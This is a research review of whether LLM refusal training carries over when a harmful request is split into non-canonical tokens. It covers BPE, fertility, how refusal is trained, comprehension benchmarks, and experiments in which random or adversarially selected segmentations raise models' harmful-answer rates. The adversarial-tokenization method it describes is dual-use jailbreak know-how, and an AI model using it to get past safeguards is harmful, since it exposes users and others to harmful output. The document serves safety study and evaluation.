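# Does refusal carry over when the same meaning is split into different tokens?

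## What a segmentation is and how refusal is trained

Large language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and a separate program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens from that vocabulary before the model processes it. A segmentation is one way of splitting a string into these tokens. Most strings have many possible segmentations, but the tokenizer normally returns the same one every time.

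Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests. The tokenizer splits the training examples in its usual way, so the model learns to refuse requests split that way. Refusal may not always carry over to the same request split differently. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) cites earlier findings that models can follow text split letter by letter, and that a change of segmentation alone can still make a model less likely to refuse. Tokenizers also split words in some languages, such as Turkish, into more pieces than English words, so refusal may be weaker in those languages for the same reason. Whether the two problems have the same cause depends on how tokenizers and refusal training work.

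### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data-compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words badly.

BPE learns its vocabulary from a body of text. It starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbours, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until it has made the number of merges the developer chose. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merge joins "r" to a marker for the end of a word. The next merges build "lo", then "low", then "er" at the end of a word. To split a new word, the tokenizer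 starts with the word's characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lower", which was not one of the four, becomes "low" + "er".

Today's tokenizers usually start from bytes instead of characters, but otherwise the procedure is much the same. Because the merges have a fixed order, each text has only one possible result, called its canonical segmentation. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that BPE tokens also do not cross the spaces between words, so the same word between spaces always gets the same tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test: a sequence of tokens is canonical if decoding it into text and tokenizing that text returns the original sequence. Any other sequence that decodes to the same text is an alternative segmentation (papers also say "non-canonical tokenization"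 or "retokenization").

Alternative segmentations exist because BPE keeps its intermediate tokens, so "lo" stays in the vocabulary after "low" is added. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the word "revolution" and a small vocabulary that contains every single letter plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical segmentation is the single token "revolution". Without that token, "re", "ol" and "ution" can each be kept whole or spelled out in letters. These three choices are independent, so they give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 segmentations, for nine in total, including the canonical one.

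Wolf and colleagues measure an alternative segmentation's distance from the canonical one by its depth, the number of extra tokens it has. The canonical segmentation of "revolution" is a single token, so the four tokens "re" + "v" + "ol" + "ution" have depth 3. The ten single letters have depth 9. A real BPE vocabulary would also contain the intermediate tokens that are merged to form "ution" and "revolution", so the word would have more possible segmentations. These counts multiply across the words of a phrase, so ten words with nine segmentations each allow about 3.5 billion segmentations of the phrase.

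Depth is nearly always positive in the experiments, because researchers usually make alternatives by splitting canonical tokens further. It can also be negative, because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order rather than using the longest tokens available. Vieira and colleagues show that GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "Thinging" into three tokens, "T" + "hing" + "ing", although it could be covered by two, "Th" + "inging", which gives that alternative a depth of −1.

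Refusal depends most on which of these sequences a model sees in training. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. These documents and the example conversations used afterward all go through the tokenizer, so they contain only canonical segmentations. Wolf and colleagues note one exception, which is that alternative sequences can occasionally appear when a model later trains on its own outputs. Not all tokenizers use BPE, either. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with Unigram, a probabilistic method that allows several valid segmentations of the same text, but describes BPE as the de facto standard.

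A model will still produce an answer to a kind of sequence that never occurred in its training, but training on canonical prompts does not specify what that answer should be. A model has segmentation invariance if it behaves the same whichever segmentation of a string it receives. Any such invariance is a by-product of training for something else.

### Fertility and morphemes

Depth describes one segmentation of one string. To describe how finely a tokenizer cuts a whole language, researchers use fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, writes it as

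$$\text{Fertility} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |t(w_i)|$$

where N is the number of words in a text and |t(wᵢ)| is the number of tokens that the tokenizer uses for the i-th word. The lowest possible value is 1, as *TokSuite* (2025) notes in comparing tokenizers, and it would mean that every word in the text has a token of its own. Fertility per word is the usual measure, although *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) points out that one can also count tokens per character or per byte.

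Fertility tends to be higher in morphologically rich languages, which pack a lot of grammar into each word. The Turkish word "evlerimizden", for example, means "from our houses". It consists of four morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning. These are "ev" (house), "ler" (the plural), "imiz" (our) and "den" (from). English uses three words for the same phrase, and only the plural ending attaches to the noun.

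Altinok works through the sentence "Evlerimizden ayrıldık ve Ankara'ya döndük" ("We left our houses and returned to Ankara"), split mostly at morpheme boundaries. It has 13 tokens over six words, counting the full stop as a word, so its fertility is about 2.17. Fertility doesn't measure where the splits fall. A tokenizer that split "evlerimizden" into "evl" + "eri" + "miz" + "den" would also use four tokens and score the same, although two of its three boundaries fall inside a morpheme. Alqahtani and colleagues criticize fertility in general because similar scores can hide very different treatment of a language's word structure, and because the measure correlates only weakly with how well models perform.

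Fertility and depth are easy to confuse because both go up as pieces get smaller. If a tokenizer normally splits "evlerimizden" into four tokens, the word adds four to the fertility count but has a depth of 0.

### How developers train refusal

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, has learned to continue text and will often continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. Developers change this in post-training, a set of shorter stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers mix harmful requests paired with refusals into a much larger set of ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. For each example, training lowers the quantity

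$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the request, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the example answer, and π is the probability that the model gives to each answer token after the request and the answer so far. In practice x is a sequence of tokens, the canonical one. No term in the sum refers to any other segmentation of the same request.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing work from 2023, reports that a training mix with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to roughly 95% of harmful prompts.

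The next stage is usually preference training. The model trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and learns to make that answer more likely relative to the other. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which extends safety training to many languages, describes one way to produce such pairs. For each harmful request, the model writes three answers, then a fourth under an instruction that forces a refusal. The answers differ in quality but are all in the model's own style. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

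The Allen Institute for AI publishes the intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so researchers can measure what each training stage contributes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, to test OLMo 3 at different stages of training. It reports the unsafe-response rate, which is the share of requests that the model answered harmfully, according to a judge. The rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised it again, and the finished assistant had a rate of 3.9%. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report on the previous generation, shows a similar pattern for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose safety score fell from 94.6 after supervised fine-tuning to 93.7 after preference training and 93.3 at the end.

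In these two families, then, models learn to refuse almost entirely from example answers. Preference training can also teach refusal, but the judge that ranked answers for OLMo 2 scored them on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, not harmlessness. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained base models directly on safety data by different methods, and a preference method came out well ahead. On a set of 420 harmful prompts, some of them disguised, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time as a base model, 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% after preference training. Preference training needs pairs of answers and so used a different training set, which may account for some of the gap. Still, two models "trained to refuse" can differ this much, so results about one model's refusals may not hold for another's.

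Refusal training has also changed for the largest commercial models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which scores the safety of the model's answer instead of training the model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The model may then answer in part or redirect to something safe. Such training could depend less on how the request is split into tokens, since the answer is normally in canonical tokens, but this is a conjecture. Segmentation studies have mostly tested smaller open models with the older kind of training.

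### Why the first few tokens matter

Refusals usually open with stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) reports that 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to 330 harmful instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the response of the base model, which had no refusal training, with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned in pretraining how text with such an opening tends to continue. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making these openings likely. Consistent with this, when Qi and colleagues compared the models with and without safety training token by token, the differences clustered at the start of the response.

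They attribute this to the training data, because people who write example answers do not write ones that begin by helping with a crime and then break off to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined a sample from a widely used safety dataset and found that most of the refusals state the refusal first and the reason afterwards. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds a mathematical cause, which is that training corrects early positions in the answer more strongly than later ones. The 2024 result concerns models that are now old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes safety training in current models as concentrated in the first few tokens.

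Whether the model refuses therefore depends heavily on how it processes the request before writing anything, when it has only the request's tokens to work from. If an unusual segmentation disturbs that processing enough to make the model less likely to open with a refusal, the effects of training on later parts of the response offer only weak protection.

### Mismatched generalization and two hypotheses

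Before the experiments on segmentation, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had already described the general idea behind this worry. It studied why the safety training of GPT-4 and other models of that year failed, and named one of the causes mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model learns to handle kinds of input for which safety training included no refusals. When a harmful request takes one of these forms, the model can still process it but answers as if it were harmless. Wolf and colleagues regard alternative segmentations as an especially clean case, because the text of the request stays the same, byte for byte.

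Mismatched generalization names a pattern and leaves open why refusal fails to carry over. There are two rival explanations.

One possibility is that refusal depends on token patterns. Some tokens appear much more often in the safety data's harmful requests than in its harmless ones, and training links those tokens to the opening of a refusal. Splitting the words differently removes those tokens. People who build safety datasets worry about such links. *How I Aligned Your Model* adds short harmless requests to its data because the safety examples would otherwise pair short task requests almost only with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, to words that training has linked to refusing, such as "drop" and "execute", which are also ordinary database commands. In that paper, models trained on refusals and about 22,000 general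 harmless instructions refused too much. Using 248 harmless examples built around the trigger words gave a much better balance.

On the second explanation, refusal depends on meaning. The model first combines the tokens into an internal representation of what the user wants, then refuses based on that representation. This fits the finding that a small share of refusals in the training mix protects against most harmful prompts, including those with new wording. It also fits evidence from Nguyen and colleagues that harm-related concepts are already present after pretraining, so safety training would only need to connect them to a refusal.

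Neither body of evidence settles the question. A model that reacts to a trigger word may not be reacting to a particular token. It might first reassemble "drop" from its letters and then react to the word, in which case the trigger would still work under a new segmentation. Harmful requests also share much of their vocabulary, so a model that relied on tokens could still do well on new requests.

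The explanations make different predictions. If refusal depends on token patterns, it should fall as soon as the segmentation changes, even when the model can still answer questions about the text well, and it should fall most when the change affects the words that mark the request as harmful. If refusal depends on meaning, it should last as long as comprehension does, and the two should decline together as depth increases. Training a model to process unusual segmentations of harmless text should restore refusal if the problem is poor comprehension, but should do little if refusal depends on particular tokens.

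To interpret a drop in refusal, we therefore need to know how much comprehension dropped on the same kind of input. Even if the two drops clearly differ, the model may still represent the request as harmful without that representation leading to a refusal. Researchers test this by examining the model's internal activations, for example along the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless prompts.

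### Three different comparisons

Studies relevant to this question change different things about a request, and discussions of them often don't distinguish between the changes. The word "revolution" can again serve as an example.

| Comparison | Example | Characters | Segmentation | Present in pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same string, split differently | "re" + "v" + "ol" + "ution" | identical | alternative | almost never |
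| Same word, misspelled | "revoluton" | changed | canonical | sometimes, as typing errors |
| Same meaning, another language | "devrim" (Turkish) | changed | canonical | yes, as far as the language is |

Only the first comparison isolates segmentation. The characters are identical, so the meaning is too, and any change in the model's behaviour must come from how the text was split. A misspelling usually changes the tokens, since the misspelled word seldom has its own token, but it also changes the text and may blur the meaning or turn one word into another. Zheng and colleagues found signs that models internally treat alternative segmentations as if they contained misspellings, but this does not make the two experiments interchangeable.

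Translation changes even more. The words are different, the translation may be loose, and the amount of training text in the two languages may differ by orders of magnitude. Safety training can differ too. The OLMo 2 developers state that their model is "not trained for multilingual tasks", and its example data came mostly from collections built for other purposes. Such a model might refuse less in Turkish because it has had few Turkish refusals to learn from, because its Turkish is poor, or because the tokenizer cuts Turkish words into many pieces.

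The experiments on alternative segmentations are not evidence for the last explanation, even though the model receives words in fragments in both cases, because the usual split of a Turkish word is its canonical split. If a tokenizer cuts "evlerimizden" into four tokens, it does so every time the word appears, so the model has seen that sequence as often as the word occurs in its pretraining data. Pretraining never contained the sequence that splits "revolution" into four pieces. The Turkish word may be missing from the safety data, and then mismatched generalization can apply to it, but that gap in language coverage would exist even if the word were a single token.

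So a fall in refusal at depth 3 in English does not predict a fall in Turkish at depth 0. The effect would carry over only to the extent that refusal falls because the model has to assemble words from pieces, familiar or not. If it falls because the pieces are unfamiliar, languages with high fertility should be largely unaffected, except for words too rare for the model to have learned their usual split. Separating these causes within Turkish would require giving a model the same Turkish request in its canonical segmentation and in another.

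## Comprehension tests: do models understand text that is split differently?

A model can't meaningfully refuse a request it doesn't understand, so researchers test comprehension on harmless tasks with known answers. They give the model the same questions in canonical and alternative segmentations and compare its scores.

### English benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest English test, using three chat models and 20 benchmarks. Eleven benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of subjects such as school science and common sense, and nine ask for free-form answers, for example to trivia questions or mathematics problems. For each question, the researchers drew a segmentation at random from all those that cut the canonical tokens into smaller ones. They also tried making every character its own token. The table gives the share of its canonical score that each model kept, averaged over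 the benchmarks.

| Model | Random segmentation | Character-level segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The 93.4% and 90.8% in the paper's abstract are therefore results for the best of the three models. OLMo-2-7B lost more than a quarter of its score under random segmentation. Models with higher canonical scores kept a larger share of them, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models cope better. They also varied how finely they split the text, and scores generally fell as the number of tokens grew.

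On multiple-choice tests, the percentage of its score that a model keeps overstates its comprehension, because guessing also earns points. The COPA benchmark tests knowledge of cause and effect with two options per question. OLMo-2-7B scored 93.8% on it with canonical tokenization and 60.2% when the text was split into characters, so it kept 64% of its score. But guessing alone would give 50%, so its margin over chance fell from 43.8 points to 10.2, which is 23% of the original margin. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 97.0% to 89.6% and kept 84% of its margin over chance. Qwen's ability to read text one character at a time is well supported, while OLMo's is doubtful.

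All three models kept more of their score on free answers than on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues point out that models write in canonical tokens even when the prompt is not canonical, so after a few words they have some familiar text to build on. On multiple choice, they have to answer right away, before they have written any such text. Refusal is closer to multiple choice, since a response's opening words largely determine whether it is a refusal.

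Steger and colleagues independently tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, giving it ten solved examples before each question and comparing the probabilities it assigned to the listed answers. Random segmentation lowered its accuracy from 78.1% to 71.3% on easy science questions and from 81.4% to 79.5% on questions about the physical world. Zheng and colleagues found drops of about 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B on the same two benchmarks. The solved examples may have helped Steger's model, and comparing probabilities avoids marking badly formatted replies as wrong. Part of the loss in Zheng and colleagues' larger study may therefore come from how models reply rather than how well they understand the text.

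Some tasks become easier for a model when the text is split differently, which shows that the model can use the unfamiliar token sequences. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100" + "000" + "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting the text into characters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%.

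Still, splitting the same text differently can affect how models perform even simple tasks. *Say Anything but This* (2026) analysed more than 11,000 trials in which open models had to replace words in a text. It reports a "non-trivial rate" of phantom edits, which occur when a model treats two token sequences for the same text as different words.

### How the ability develops in training

To find out when models acquire this robustness, Zheng and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 from successive training stages on open-ended instructions split into characters. The base models failed badly. At best, about 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words, and one began its reply to a recipe request with "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

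Trouble reading the split text was not the main cause of the base models' failure. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat single words that they had split into characters. The base model got 90.8% right and the chat model 92.0%. They then showed each model a misspelled word and a correct word split into characters, and asked which was misspelled. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the chat model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So both models recognize the split words but seem to take them for misspellings. A base model's task is to continue a text in the same style, which here means producing more misspellings, while a chat model has learned to reply fluently whatever the user's message looks like.

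An experiment on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, supports this explanation. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 79% of the words in its replies to character-level instructions were common English words. When the researchers removed the markers that separate the instruction from the response in the training data, the share fell to 7%. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked about as well as the usual markers. The claim that robustness "arises" in instruction tuning is therefore true only of fluent answers, because models can already recognize the words after pretraining.

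Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed the same development in finer steps, using intermediate versions of OLMo-2-7B. Their main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They gave the model up to 151 segmentations of each problem and had it always choose the most probable next token, so that any difference between its programs came from the segmentation. If c of the n segmentations of a problem lead to a correct program, the chance that a random selection of k segmentations includes at least one success is

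$$\text{pass}(k) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the researchers averaged this over the problems. The resulting score rose gradually through pretraining and jumped at supervised fine-tuning.

But success on canonical prompts rose at the same points. Jain and colleagues conclude that robustness to segmentation improves with general competence rather than emerging as a separate skill. Part of the jump at fine-tuning therefore comes from models becoming better able to do the task at all. Models did better on canonical prompts throughout, by the smallest margin for Qwen3-8B and by much larger margins for Gemma and Pythia models. Typing errors in the problem descriptions reduced success less than resegmentation did.

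A second experiment tested whether the model could read resegmented text without giving it a problem to solve. Jain and colleagues measured how well OLMo-2-7B predicted 50 Wikipedia passages in their canonical form, first with no preceding text and then with a resegmented copy of the same passage before each one. They measured prediction error in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm, where higher values mean worse predictions. Without the copy, the average was about 2.5 nats per token, equivalent to a typical probability of 8% for the correct next token. With the copy, it was 0.06 nats, or 94%. The model could therefore recover nearly the whole passage from token sequences of a kind it had almost never seen. Its ability to use the copy also grew during pretraining, which agrees with the word-repetition test.

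### Twenty-seven languages

English is the easiest case because much of the text that developers use to build tokenizers and train models is in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) extended the test to 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. They included large European languages, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Swahili. They did not include Turkish, Finnish or Kazakh, but they did include Hungarian and Basque, which are also morphologically rich.

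They tested three chat models on six tasks. For each question, they sampled random segmentations of the whole prompt, including the instruction and answer options, with five random seeds. They left the system prompt and special tokens unchanged. The table shows the relative drop (the share of the canonical score that a model lost), averaged across languages.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
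|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 27.5% | 19.9% | 7.9% |
| MLQA (finding an answer in a passage) | 24.4% | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| Global-MMLU-Lite (general knowledge) | 20.4% | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Multi-ARC (school science) | 24.3% | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| Multi-HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 25.8% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 20.2% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| Average, random segmentation | 23.7% | 11.4% | 9.9% |
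| Average, character level | 41.0% | 16.1% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B, which was tested in both studies, lost about 12% under random segmentation in the English study and nearly twice as much in the multilingual one. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and sampling method differ, but results within the multilingual study also suggest that models handle unusual splits better in English. As Ghosh and Jyothi made the splits finer, Llama's accuracy fell steeply in German, French and Portuguese and less in English. Qwen's accuracy in English stayed close to its canonical level throughout, and Gemma's fell sharply in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque. Larger models did somewhat better. On the mathematics task, the drop was 21.1% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 16.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

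Longer input might explain the losses, since alternative segmentations usually have more tokens. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science test with segmentations within 5% of the canonical length. They report that the accuracy gap largely persisted, but its size depended on the language. With segmentations at or slightly above the canonical length, accuracy went from 88.0% to 87.9% in English and from 80.9% to 81.3% in French, but fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic.

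Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that sensitivity is significantly greater in languages with higher fertility, which they call the fragmentation rate. Their regression supports something narrower. It compares questions within one language and predicts whether the model answers a question correctly under an alternative segmentation:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 F$$

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, C is 1 if the model answered the canonical version correctly and 0 otherwise, and F is the question's fertility in the canonical segmentation. For English, β₂ was −1.11 (p-value 0.021), so an extra 0.1 tokens per word is associated with about 10% lower odds of a correct answer, even among questions the model answered correctly in canonical form.

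Ghosh and Jyothi also report negative coefficients for three other languages. Those for Basque (−0.14) and Italian (−0.15) are about an eighth the size of the English one. The Chinese coefficient (−0.97) is close to the English one, although tokens per word is a less natural measure for a language written without spaces. The paper gives a p-value only for English. So within English, questions with more fragmented words are more fragile. Testing whether more fragmented languages are more fragile would require comparing languages while holding other factors equal, especially the amount of training text. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that their study does not separate these factors.

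The main analysis leaves out Bengali, Gujarati, Armenian, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Llama does not officially support these languages, and Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, which leaves few other ways to split the text. Many Armenian sentences have just one valid segmentation under Qwen's tokenizer. An average Gujarati sentence has about 13, compared with around 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's.

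Ghosh and Jyothi report separate science scores for seven of the nine. The average relative drop under random segmentation works out at about 9% for Qwen and 14% for Gemma. Splitting the text into characters lowered Qwen's scores no more than random segmentation did, but Gemma's drop rose to about 24%. The most heavily fragmented languages can therefore look fairly robust because the test has little left to change, however well or poorly the model understands them. With the canonical segmentation, Qwen answered only 36.1% of the Tamil questions correctly, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. If it failed to refuse a request in Tamil, poor comprehension would be a plausible reason even at depth 0.

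### The effect of a single split

Benchmarks change many tokens at once, so they can't show which changes matter. Wolf and colleagues measured splits one at a time in the base model OLMo-2-7B. They wrote twenty harmless sentences and, at every position the vocabulary allowed, replaced one canonical token with two smaller ones. They then measured how much harder it became for the model to predict a fixed continuation y*:

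$$\Delta_i = \log \pi(y^* \mid \mathbf{t}_c) - \log \pi(y^* \mid \mathbf{t}^{(i)})$$

where t_c is the sentence in its canonical segmentation and t⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same sentence with one split.

Across 526 split positions, the median change was +0.11 nats, which makes the continuation about 10% less likely. In 39.2% of cases, the split made the continuation easier to predict. The largest change, 4.02 nats, came from splitting "river" into "riv" + "er" in a sentence about a canyon, which made the continuation about 56 times less likely. Among the splits that made the continuation harder to predict, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total increase in nats. The distribution was very similar for Wikipedia text, but the median was higher for computer code, at 0.29 nats.

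Predicting which splits will do damage is hard. Wolf and colleagues tried to predict the change from seven features, such as how rare the token was and where it was split. The sentence a split came from explained 18% of the variance, and adding all seven features raised this only to 21%.

Depth also only partly predicts how much splitting affects a text, so two requests at the same depth may be affected quite differently. The researchers made 50 random series of up to 20 splits in each of sixteen sentences. Prediction got harder with depth in every sentence, but at very different rates. The increase common to all sentences accounted for 36% of the variance, differences between sentences for 43%, and the particular series of splits for the remaining 21%. In nine sentences, each further split increased the difficulty by more than the last. In four, each increased it by less, and in three there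 was no clear trend.

These measurements come from a base model, and supervised fine-tuning changes which positions are sensitive. Only about 10% of the base model's pattern survived fine-tuning in Olmo 3, and 30 to 44% in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1. Damage was still concentrated in a few positions, to about the same degree at every training stage. The chat version of a model will therefore also have fragile words, but a map of the base model's fragile words is of little use for finding them.

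Average accuracy over random segmentations can be high even when a model does very badly on a few of them. Steger and colleagues found an extreme case in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned, on canonical text only, to play a word game about letters. Its accuracy was 94.0% on canonical prompts, 64.2% on random segmentations, and 6.1% on the worst segmentation they found for each question. Fine-tuning on several segmentations narrowed the gap considerably. Letter games depend unusually heavily on how words are split, and the model was small, so a gap this large may not be typical. But it means that a refusal rate measured on random segmentations cannot be taken as the rate on the worst ones.

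### Task accuracy and refusal

The benchmark results suggest that when a strong model refuses far less often on differently split English text, lost comprehension is unlikely to be the reason. Qwen-2.5-7B kept over 90% of its performance even when text was split into single characters. Lost comprehension is a more plausible explanation for OLMo-2-7B, which Wolf and colleagues used in most of their refusal experiments, and more plausible still in many other languages. Most of the models in these studies have 14 billion parameters or fewer. If robustness continues to grow with capability, today's largest models should understand differently split text better than any of the models tested.

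Poor comprehension can also hide a failure to refuse. The unsafe-response rate counts only harmful answers, and a detailed harmful answer is evidence that the model understood the request. A model that misreads a request is more likely to produce something useless, which a judge will usually count as safe. The unsafe-response rate may therefore level off or fall at great depth without the model having become any safer.

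Accuracy on harmless questions doesn't measure refusal directly, because these benchmarks contain nothing to refuse. A science question with four options also provides enough context that the model can often find the answer after misreading a word or two. But a harmful request may be a single short sentence with only one or two words that make it harmful. Since a single split can matter as much as it did for "river", the fairest comparison would test comprehension and refusal on the same request, split the same way.

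## Refusal tests: the same request under different segmentations

To test whether refusal depends on segmentation, researchers take a harmful request that a model normally refuses and give it the exact same text split into different tokens. Wolf and colleagues ran the cleanest such test, on the chat version of OLMo-2-7B. They gave it 200 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, in its usual chat format, and used another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge whether the answers were harmful. They repeated part of the test on two smaller models. The table gives the unsafe-response rates.

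| Model | Canonical | Random, 21 to 40 extra tokens | Selected to defeat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.0% | 22.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0% | not tested | 32.0% |
| gemma-3-4b | 3.0% | not tested | 38.5% |

OLMo went from giving no harmful answers to giving them in more than a fifth of attempts, even though the splits were random. Most AdvBench requests are one short sentence, so this many splits break up most of the longer words. One or two splits could have a much smaller effect.

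The canonical and selected rates come from runs in which the models always chose the most probable next token. Wolf and colleagues also sampled eight answers per request from the models' probabilities. With selected segmentations, 45.8% of OLMo's sampled answers were harmful, compared with 39.4% of Llama's and 37.2% of gemma's.

The 77.2% of random attempts that produced no harmful answer were probably not all refusals. OLMo-2-7B reads split text less reliably than many other models, so it may have misread some of the requests. If so, the share it understood and refused is lower than 77.2% by an unknown amount.

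### Random and selected segmentations

Random segmentation is the fairest test of whether refusal generalizes, because the model's answers have no influence on which segmentations it receives. Selected segmentations measure something else. Let u(t) be 1 if the model answers harmfully when it receives segmentation t, and 0 if it doesn't. For N requests, with T(xⱼ) as the set of alternative segmentations of the j-th request, the average rate and the worst-case rate are

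$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|T(x_j)|}\sum_{t \in T(x_j)} u(t), \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{t \in T(x_j)} u(t)$$

The worst-case rate is always at least as high as the average and can be far higher. If one in a thousand segmentations of every request defeated refusal, the average rate would be 0.1% and the worst-case rate 100%. Even a short sentence can have billions of segmentations, so refusal can generalize very well and still have a high worst-case rate. The 40.0% for OLMo is a lower bound on the true worst case, because no search can try every segmentation.

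Of the two OLMo figures, 22.8% is a share of attempts and 40.0% is a share of requests. When the model receives a request in several random segmentations, it has several chances to give a harmful answer, so the share of requests with at least one harmful answer would be above 22.8%. Part of the gap may therefore come from trying each request several times.

The random result matters more for understanding what refusal training teaches a model, but it exists for only one model. The selected results matter for security, because developers must assume an attacker will look for the weakest point.

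Wolf and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the model would stop refusing under selected segmentations. They measured how strongly the model favoured refusing the canonical version. Given one request that the model stopped refusing and one that it still refused, this measure ranked the pair correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A firm refusal in an ordinary safety test therefore does not indicate that the model will still refuse when the segmentation changes. Measures of how much single splits disturbed the model's predictions did slightly better, at 62 to 64%. We would expect them to do better still if refusal failed mainly because the model had trouble reading the text. Wolf and colleagues made these predictions before correcting an error in their evaluation and did not recompute them.

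### How much the judge matters

The error omitted the marker that opens the assistant's turn and a line break in the chat format. Correcting it lowered OLMo's rate under selected segmentations from 56.5% to 40.0%. Wolf and colleagues had reused the faulty code from published software, so other results for OLMo models that rely on the same code may also be inaccurate.

The choice of judge matters at least as much. Wolf and colleagues checked 56 answers that Llama-Guard had judged harmful and agreed on 39 (70%). Of the rest, nine did not address the request, seven were refusals, and one was degenerate text. If the same share applied to the rates in the table, OLMo's 22.8% would fall to about 16% and its 40.0% to about 28%. In a second sample of 50 answers, drawn from cases where their measures disagreed, Llama-Guard flagged all 26 harmful ones, so its errors seem to be mostly false positives.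 One person labelled both samples, and the answers predate the correction.

Wolf and colleagues judged the answers again with the classifier from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. This classifier gave lower rates throughout. For a version of OLMo that they had trained further on its own answers to canonical prompts, the rate under selected segmentations was 32.5% according to Llama-Guard and 13.0% according to HarmBench. The original model had a higher rate than this version under both judges. The effect therefore also appears with the stricter judge, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two or more, and rates from studies with different judges are not comparable.

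### Earlier evidence

Geh, Shao and Van Den Broeck (2025) first showed in *Adversarial Tokenization* that selected segmentations can get harmful answers from safety-trained models without changing the text. They found this in all three models they tested.

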